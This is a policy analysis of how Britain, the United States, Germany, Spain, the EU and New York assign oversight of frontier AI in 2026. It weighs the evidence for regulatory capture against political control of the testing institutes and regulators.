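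The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British law and policy, including the lack of powers to demand access, require incident reports and halt a release. It also wants independent checks on companies' safety claims and better protection for whistleblowers, who could tell the institute about risks that a developer had hidden.

But most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee acknowledges that they are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines in the United States. A developer might then delay its British launch, and British firms that wanted the model would probably complain to ministers. If the White House again told companies to withhold their models, the companies would have to choose between following that instruction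 and selling in Britain. The power would still be useful against a company that was reluctant to cooperate for its own reasons.

Companies would also have more reason to lobby an institute that could stop a release. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving enforcement to a separate regulator and leaving the institute to test models and publish its findings. The two bodies would have to share information well, which the offshore drilling offices failed to do.

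In October the government announced a set of measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which the Cabinet Office issued jointly with the institute. The measures include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). But in mid-November the institute still could not compel a company to share a model. The principles for an international agreement that Burnham set out on 30 November include independent verification.

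Cavanaugh and Camilleri would widen the institute's mandate differently, by having it help build a British industry of firms that test and certify AI. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute would help companies become trusted providers and would advise on the standards government buyers should demand. It would also depend less on early access to American models.

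This would add a partly promotional purpose more than a new sector. An institute meant to help British testing firms grow might hesitate to say their tests were poor. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would reduce this risk by having a separate body, the UK Accreditation Service, certify the firms. They also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff, which is the specialists' usual objection to a wider mandate.

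### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI had an unstable year even before its second renaming. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed them within days. Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked companies to withhold models from Britain. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute took over as acting director.

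On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that, according to two former officials, CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

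Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others thought closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A testing body whose director speaks to the president may get a dangerous model delayed without the public learning why.

The available evidence meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The public has an interest in knowing how models perform, though some findings, such as a detailed method for breaking into computers, should stay secret. Ending all publication looks like a shift away from that interest, but nobody has shown that developers asked for it. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. The request could be selfish, since a developer might prefer a well-funded tester without powers to a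 strict regulator, but it is hard to reconcile with a campaign to silence CAISSI.

The administration had also been tougher on developers than a captured government would be. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to another model at the administration's request. Both companies objected that the measures were excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Political control therefore describes what happened to CAISSI better than industry capture does. The arrangement could still make capture easier later, because a company that won over a few White House officials could influence the tester without persuading any of its scientists.

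A wider remit would probably not have protected CAISSI. Its parent institute serves nearly every American industry, but that did not prevent White House intervention. The Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have founding statutes and multi-member boards, yet both have lost much of their independence from the president. At most, a wider remit might have led banks or hospitals that relied on CAISSI's reports to complain when the reports stopped.

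A law requiring the centre to publish its findings, with an exception for dangerous details, would address the problem more directly. Officials could still delay or weaken a report, but stopping publication would be illegal. The British institute also sits inside a government department, and its vice-chair advises the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Being close to ministers has not stopped it from publishing, but that may depend on who is in office, because no law would prevent a future minister from copying the American arrangement.

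### The proposals for a body modelled on FINRA

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body led by the United States. He modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that American brokers pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process was shown to work.

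Hassabis wanted a board of independent technical experts, with federal oversight. Industry would pay, because skilled testers and computing are expensive. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on its test methods.

Three days later Bloomberg reported, in the story that Claims Journal republished, that the White House was considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The new regulator would report to the SEC. The planners had apparently not decided how the regulator would be funded, which tests it would run or what the SEC's role would be. Congress gave the SEC authority over securities, not AI models, so the regulator might have needed a law before it could block a model's release.

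Supporters mainly argued that the proposal would make testing more predictable. Developers had just seen the government restrict some models at short notice, and they wanted to know in advance what tests a model had to pass. Industry funding would also let the body compete for staff whom CAISSI could never afford. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's proposal, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

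Their agreement fits Macey's theory that industries want regulators of their own. Rival developers could all gain from keeping newcomers out, as railways and truckers did, and a testing requirement that OpenAI could easily afford might seriously hinder a start-up. But developers may also want testing because they fear what a rival's model could do. The requirement would eventually bind them too, unlike CAISI's agreements.

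The Treasury-backed plan aimed to satisfy Silicon Valley as well as Wall Street firms that were worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, and both industries would have helped to set safety standards. Supporters of broad mandates should like this feature, because banks lose money when a model helps someone break into their systems and so would have had a reason to resist lenient cybersecurity tests. They would have had much less reason to press for tests of whether a model deceives its developers. The plan would have provided this counterweight without making the body responsible for regulating banks.

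The Council on Foreign Relations authors accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable, but they worry about who would pay for it. They compare industry funding to that of the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry representatives, but critics fear "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest that gradually change the board's priorities.

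The comparison with FINRA also understates the problem. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can survive losing almost any one of them. A body overseeing frontier models would get most of its money from about half a dozen developers. That is closer to the Office of Thrift Supervision's dependence on its largest thrift. Compulsory fees set by law would reduce the danger, since no developer could threaten to stop paying.

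Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, propose dividing the work instead. The people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean would receive funding only from outside the industry. Developers could pay for testing equipment shared by many evaluators. This would keep developers' money away from the decisions where a small change in wording could be worth the most to them.

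They also think the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Hassabis's list of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities is open to this criticism, as is the narrower remit that the British institute adopted in 2025.

This is an argument for a broad purpose, and it has some force, because whoever decides what to test also decides which harms officials will hear about. But testers can learn very little about a model's effect on wages from 30 days in a laboratory, though they can learn whether it helps to design a virus. Adding jobs and inequality to their list might only take staff away from the work they can do well. Another public body could study those effects after release if developers had to give it data on how people used their models.

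Security makes independence even harder. The body would hold unreleased models from every frontier developer, which would make it a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be state secrets. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that the body could become an unofficial branch of the intelligence services. It also predicts that governments in Europe and Asia will resist an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards.

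The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the draft circulated inside the government before the effort stalled.

### Self-policing and the Clayton task force

By September the White House preferred to let companies police themselves. An official told Curi (2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*) that "these people are not 12-year-olds" and that the leading developers should first agree on what they wanted. The official also said companies were free to slow down their own models if they thought the danger was so great.

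Self-policing is more credible when someone independent checks it, but people disagreed about who that should be. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing non-profit evaluators were too close to the developers. Critics singled out people at METR, a research group that had investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, for their links to effective altruism. Many members of that movement, which aims to do good through evidence and reasoning, worry about AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident was also married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

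METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. Others pointed out that AI research is a small field and that people who have worked for developers are well suited to testing their models. The criticism is a fair reason to disclose such ties and to keep people with close ties off particular cases, but it does not show that METR was lenient.

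The alternatives have conflicts of interest too. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems, but for paying clients. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but they would also learn each other's secrets. If they reviewed one another every year, they might start to go easy on each other. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that companies' voluntary openness was good but that relying on their goodwill was not enough.

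At the end of September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among the other members. The task force reports to Trump and Wiles. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

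Those consulted represent a broad range of interests, but consultation gives them less influence than a vote or a right to sue would. On 9 October the task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. It has no known regulatory powers, so enforcement would presumably depend on other agencies or on White House pressure on companies.

Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for its work. That period runs until about mid-February 2027. The task force commissioned a study from the president's science and technology advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. In early November the administration had still not said how it would check whether companies were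 keeping to the accord.

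## What happens when AI is given to regulators with wider remits

The American and British testing institutes have experts but no power over developers. Several other public bodies can fine companies or demand documents, but AI is only one of their responsibilities. The European Union offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because its AI Act sets the same rules for all 27 member states but lets each government choose who enforces them. Germany added enforcement to its network regulator's duties, while Spain set up an agency for AI alone.

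The Act makes the European Commission, not either of these authorities, responsible for overseeing the makers of general-purpose models. The national authorities mostly oversee AI systems in use, such as software that ranks job applicants, so they deal with thousands of companies instead of a handful.

### Germany's network regulator

Germany's Bundesnetzagentur regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways, and has roughly 3,000 staff. EU governments had to name their AI authorities by 2 August 2025, but Germany's law took effect almost a year late, on 29 July 2026. According to Bundesnetzagentur (2026), its new AI work covers the management of workers, critical infrastructure and education. The regulator also receives complaints from the public about any breach of the EU AI Act.

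The Bundesnetzagentur's AI remit is narrower than it first looks. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes it responsible for whatever the law does not assign to another authority, but the law assigns a great deal to others. BaFin, the financial regulator, oversees AI in the financial activities of 25 kinds of institution, from banks to pension funds. Product safety authorities oversee AI in the products they already check. The federal states are responsible for media companies and their own public bodies.

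The Bundesnetzagentur says this gives oversight to whoever has the most relevant expertise, and lets companies "keep the contact persons they are already familiar with". That is a sensible way to preserve expertise, but it removes much of the protection a broad mandate might offer. A bank with a grievance against an AI developer will usually take it to BaFin, so the Bundesnetzagentur will hear less from an industry that could have offset the developers' influence.

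The law protects some decisions from politicians better than others. A chamber made up of the Bundesnetzagentur's president and two vice-presidents oversees high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections. The chamber may not take instructions from anyone, and it must report to parliament every year, starting in March 2027. But if the regulator suspects a federal tax authority is breaking the rules, it needs the finance ministry's agreement to act. If the two do not agree by a deadline, the case passes to the ministry, which is responsible for the tax authorities.

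Staffing is a more immediate problem. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundestag, 2026), estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need about 33 specialist posts and 10 support posts for AI. The posts would cost about €6.2 million a year, with another €6.3 million for computer systems and a testing scheme for companies. Other federal bodies would also need staff, including 13 at the cybersecurity agency. The states would bear about two-thirds of the yearly cost to government, which shows how widely Germany has spread the work.

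The government does not seem to have met these estimates of need. Moraht (2026), in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, reported in August that the government planned no new posts for the regulator's work on digital services and platforms, and that the gap between staffing and calculated need had become huge. The Bundesnetzagentur had taken over the EU's law on online platforms in 2024 and its AI and data laws in 2026, and a law on political advertising was about to follow. Critics of broad mandates warn about this situation, but the Bundesnetzagentur has not had its AI powers long enough to show whether it will become more deferential to industry.

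There is little evidence of capture so far. In a submission to parliament from a business perspective, Kilian (2026) welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur, partly on the grounds that effective enforcement needs a uniform level of oversight. This support doesn't show that firms expect lenience, since they may want predictable rules. The regulator's leadership is mildly reassuring about political control. Its president, Klaus Müller, is a Green politician who used to lead Germany's main federation of consumer organisations, and taz's *Bundesnetzagentur* (2026) reports that he is to stay until 2032 under a government of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats.

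The Bundesnetzagentur's purpose is a better reason for concern than the number of industries it regulates. The German law covers both "market surveillance" and "support of innovation", and Müller describes the regulator as an "enabler" for the whole AI sector. Its testing scheme will help companies, especially small ones, get products to market faster. Birhane and colleagues cite German authorities' wish for an "innovation-friendly" application of the AI Act as a sign of government complicity with industry. But elected politicians may want that for their own reasons, and a scheme that helps a start-up obey the law also serves the public.

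### Spain's dedicated agency

The Spanish agency, AESIA, is based in A Coruña and regulates only AI. Spain began planning it in its 2022 budget law, well before the EU agreed on the AI Act. BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), the agency's statute in Spain's official gazette, gives it its own legal personality and autonomy in its management.

The agency is still close to the government. It is attached to the digital ministry, and esmartcity.es (2025) reports that its governing council includes six representatives of various ministries. The council appointed the current director, Alberto Gago, on its president's proposal, with effect from January 2026 (BOE, 2026). The ministry pays AESIA's costs from its own budget until parliament approves one for the agency (BOE, 2025).

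In August 2026, the cabinet allowed AESIA to sign contracts and agreements running into 2027 and 2028 that would exceed the legal limits on future spending. Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026) lists new commitments of about €6.7 million over three years, including €2 million for university chairs in AI and about €1.5 million for a regulatory testing scheme. AESIA needed the cabinet's permission to exceed the limits, so a government that disliked the agency's decisions could refuse next time. The university chairs could give AESIA access to experts who do not work for companies.

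| | Bundesnetzagentur (Germany) | AESIA (Spain) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Federal authority, with an independent chamber for some AI uses | State agency with its own legal personality |
| Other industries | Energy, telecommunications, post, rail | None |
| Staff for AI | 43 posts estimated as necessary | About 50 |
| Money | About €12.5 million a year estimated as necessary | Ministry's budget, with €6.7 million in new commitments for 2026–2028 |
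| Record by late 2026 | Advice service; AI powers since July 2026 | Completed testing scheme, 16 guides, over 1,200 enquiries answered |

So far, the dedicated agency has done more. In Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026), Gago says the agency built a team of 50 in little more than a year and a half. The 16 guides came from a testing scheme in which companies prepared for the AI Act under supervision. Officials from Poland and Lithuania have visited to learn how to apply the Act, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026).

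This gives modest support to the argument for specialisation. Spain has a little over half Germany's population, yet AESIA has more staff than the German government thought its own regulator would need for AI. But Spain started earlier, and Germany has divided the work among more bodies. Germany might also have underfunded a dedicated agency.

The record is less informative about capture, because it consists almost entirely of help for companies. Gago told a business club in October that regulation "must become a competitive advantage and not a barrier to innovation". Müller could have said the same, so creating a separate agency for AI has not given that agency a single purpose. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reports that AESIA has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. Its treatment of a powerful company that breaks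 the rules will be much better evidence about capture than its advice to companies that want to comply.

Spain also leaves a lot of AI oversight to existing authorities. A government presentation describes AESIA as the "arbiter" in a system where the central bank, the securities regulator and the insurance authority oversee AI in their own sectors (La Moncloa, 2026). The data protection agency and the judiciary's governing council also have roles. The AI governance bill was still before parliament in the summer, with amendments due by 30 June (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026).

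The two countries' systems are therefore more alike than the labels "broad" and "specialised" suggest. Both have a central AI authority close to a ministry, and both leave banks to financial regulators. The comparison will become useful when both authorities have to rule on the same product, such as a recruitment tool sold in both countries. If one repeatedly accepts evidence from the seller that the other rejects, researchers can investigate why.

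### The EU AI Office

Frontier developers answer to the EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024 inside its department for digital technology. That department also funds AI research, supports computing centres for start-ups and encourages European firms to adopt AI. The AI Office itself has units for innovation as well as for regulation and safety. It deals with few companies and both promotes and regulates AI, so it resembles the Atomic Energy Commission more than it resembles a regulator of many industries.

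The EU AI Office has far stronger powers than the British or American testing institutes. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge how the office will use these powers.

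The office's expertise is also hard to judge. In 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 staff there, but only some worked on model safety. That year the office invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for outside help assessing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Contractors can supply skills the office lacks, but some may also want work from developers. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists. German authorities can also consult the panel, so a regulator with few specialists need not rely entirely on companies for expertise.

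Better evidence of industry influence comes from the period before the office could enforce anything. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are brief, so the office had independent experts draft a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. They wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in April 2025 that developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while civil society groups had fewer chances to take part.

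Birhane and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights were optional. The third draft, in March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that developers had to assess to a list they could consider. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the process in protest.

This comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The AI Act supplies a standard for the public interest, because its definition of "systemic risk" explicitly includes harm to fundamental rights. The drafts moved away from that standard, and developers had lobbied for fewer obligations. It is less certain that lobbying caused the change. The drafters may have thought a code for advanced models should focus on the dangers those models create, such as help with biological weapons, and leave discrimination to the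 rules on particular uses. Developers also did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The copyright chapter is a small test of whether industries with opposing interests protect a regulator from capture. Publishers, musicians and film-makers wanted strict limits on the use of their work in training, and developers did not. The creative industries are well organised and took part throughout the drafting, but in July 2025 a large coalition of their associations complained that the code and related measures had failed to protect them. Their opposition may have prevented a weaker chapter, but it did not give them as much influence as developers had.

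In the drive to simplify the AI Act, companies from different industries wanted the same change, and the Commission moved towards their position. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to delay important parts of the Act for two years. The companies included the developer Mistral, as well as some that mainly use AI, such as Airbus and the bank BNP Paribas. The Commission at first refused, but in November it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, by up to 16 months for systems in areas such as recruitment. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted industry's call for simplification.

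Several governments also wanted a delay, the American administration was criticising European technology rules, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the Act were late. The Commission would probably have proposed some postponement even without the companies' letter. The letter still matters because the case for broad mandates relies on companies that use AI opposing those that build it, and many of them took the same side on the cost and timing of regulation.

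The November proposal would also widen the AI Office's remit to cover AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. The office would do more work on the uses of AI but would supervise few new companies with opposing interests, so supporters of broad mandates would have little reason to expect the change to give it more protection from capture.

### Britain's existing regulators

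Britain has relied on its existing regulators to oversee AI. In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked them to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, each in its own field. Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, gives the examples of the Financial Conduct Authority for AI in finance and the medicines regulator for AI in medical devices. He finds that this approach can allow quick responses but may leave coverage inconsistent.

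Reviews have repeatedly found that British regulators lack AI skills. In *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Aitken, Leslie and colleagues (2022) found gaps in knowledge and proposed a shared centre of expertise for all regulators. In a January 2025 plan for the government, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote that some regulators' needs were urgent.

The government offered £10 million in February 2024 to improve regulators' AI skills. A House of Commons committee called this clearly insufficient that May. Split equally among a dozen regulators, the money would come to about £830,000 each, which would pay fewer than six specialists for a year at the top salary the AI Security Institute advertised in 2025.

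AI expertise also varies between regulators. Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, telecommunications and online safety, said in 2024 that it had about 60 AI experts. Its remit is broad and growing, so a broad regulator does not have to lack expertise. It charges the industries it regulates, and it received new money and staff to prepare for the Online Safety Act. Smaller regulators with narrower remits often have no comparable team. This fits the view that a regulator's budget matters more than the breadth of its remit.

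Ofcom has also shown how an existing regulator can use general powers to act quickly, without waiting for a law on AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people. But legislators had written the Online Safety Act mainly for websites where people share content with each other. The Act did not cover every way of using a chatbot, so Ofcom could not investigate everything that Grok did outside X.

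In finance, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury were taking a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It asked for clearer guidance and for tests of how the system would cope with an AI-related shock. The regulators' preference for existing rules suited many firms, but the regulators also argued, reasonably, that detailed rules on AI would soon be out of date. The committee's findings are stronger evidence that the regulators were cautious than that industry had captured them.

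The UK's Competition and Markets Authority covers nearly the whole economy and had been studying large technology companies' investments in AI developers. In January 2025, ministers pushed out its chairman, Marcus Bokkerink, because they wanted the authority to do more for economic growth, and they were open about this. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had once run Amazon's British business. Nobody has shown that Amazon or any other company asked for the change, so it looks like political control rather than industry capture.

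### New York's financial regulator

New York has assigned frontier AI to its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, industries that have little in common with AI. The state's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, which it did in 2026. The final version creates an office for frontier AI inside the department. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has no enforcement record.

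The department has some relevant experience. It has licensed virtual currency businesses since 2015, and in 2017 it issued one of the first detailed cybersecurity rules for American financial firms. Staff who know how to examine a bank's defences could ask useful questions about how a developer protects its models from theft. They would have much more trouble judging whether a developer has tested its models properly for deception. Banks also pay well for many of the same technical skills.

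The range of industries the department regulates might help a little against capture, since banks and insurers want strict cybersecurity and already know its officials. But the new office will deal only with AI developers, so in practice it could behave like a specialised agency even though it is part of a financial regulator.

The department normally funds its work by charging the industries it oversees. If it funds the AI office the same way, a few developers will provide most of the office's income. But unlike American thrifts, they could not switch regulators without leaving the New York market.

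The department's work on virtual currency also shows the risk of a revolving door. Its first head, Benjamin Lawsky, wrote the state's licensing rules for virtual currency businesses and left in 2015, soon after they were finished, to start a consultancy. Critics in the industry complained that he could sell advice on rules he had written. This resembles "regulatory schooling" more than leniency, since many of the companies thought the rules were too strict. The head of an AI office would have similar opportunities.

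The clearest evidence of industry influence in New York is how the law changed before it was final. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill. The final version cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, dropped the ban and moved closer to a law that California had passed in the meantime. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for a large developer, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue.

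Hochul had a legitimate reason to want similar rules in both states, so the changes do not prove capture. The final law also created a dedicated office to oversee developers, which California's law did not. But the lobbying weakened the rules before any regulator could apply them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's AI inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows that a regulator with a broad remit can investigate AI companies without a new law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

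Later in October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. According to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the commission was relying on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

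A subpoena solves part of the testing institutes' problem of getting information, because a developer cannot lawfully ignore one unless a court allows it. The FTC also does not test models before release, so it does not need the goodwill of the companies it investigates.

How much technical knowledge the FTC needs depends on the kind of case it brings. To prove deception, its lawyers can compare what a company told the public about its safeguards with what the company's own documents say, as lawyers do in every industry. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes substantial harm which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which its benefits do not outweigh. If the practice is releasing a model with a known weakness, someone has to estimate how much harm the weakness could do and what a better safeguard would have cost. The company's engineers will have their own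 estimates, and the FTC will need experts who can challenge them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has few technical experts. It set up an Office of Technology in 2023, but the office is small and has to help with cases about everything from medical data to online advertising. The whole agency has little more than 1,000 staff. It could hire outside experts or ask for help from the American testing centre, which is also small. If it had to choose, the FTC would probably bring deception cases, which its lawyers can prove, and avoid cases about the design of models.

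The FTC's legal remedies are also limited. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. It can negotiate or impose an order that changes how the company behaves, then seek penalties if the company violates it. Such an order could still matter a good deal to a developer, since it often lasts 20 years.

The inquiries are evidence against the idea that AI companies have captured the commission, because a captured agency would be unlikely to question their executives under oath. They are weaker evidence that a broad mandate protects it, because the president can dismiss any commissioner and the commission's chairman sits on the White House's AI task force. In July 2025 the White House told the commission to review earlier cases that might burden AI innovation, and in December the commission cancelled an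 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The commission's choice of AI cases has changed with the White House's priorities, so it may be independent of the industry but still subject to the president's influence.

By early December 2026 the commission had not announced the outcome of the inquiries. If it settles with the companies, the terms will show whether its staff understood the technology well enough to ask for specific changes or accepted promises they could not check.
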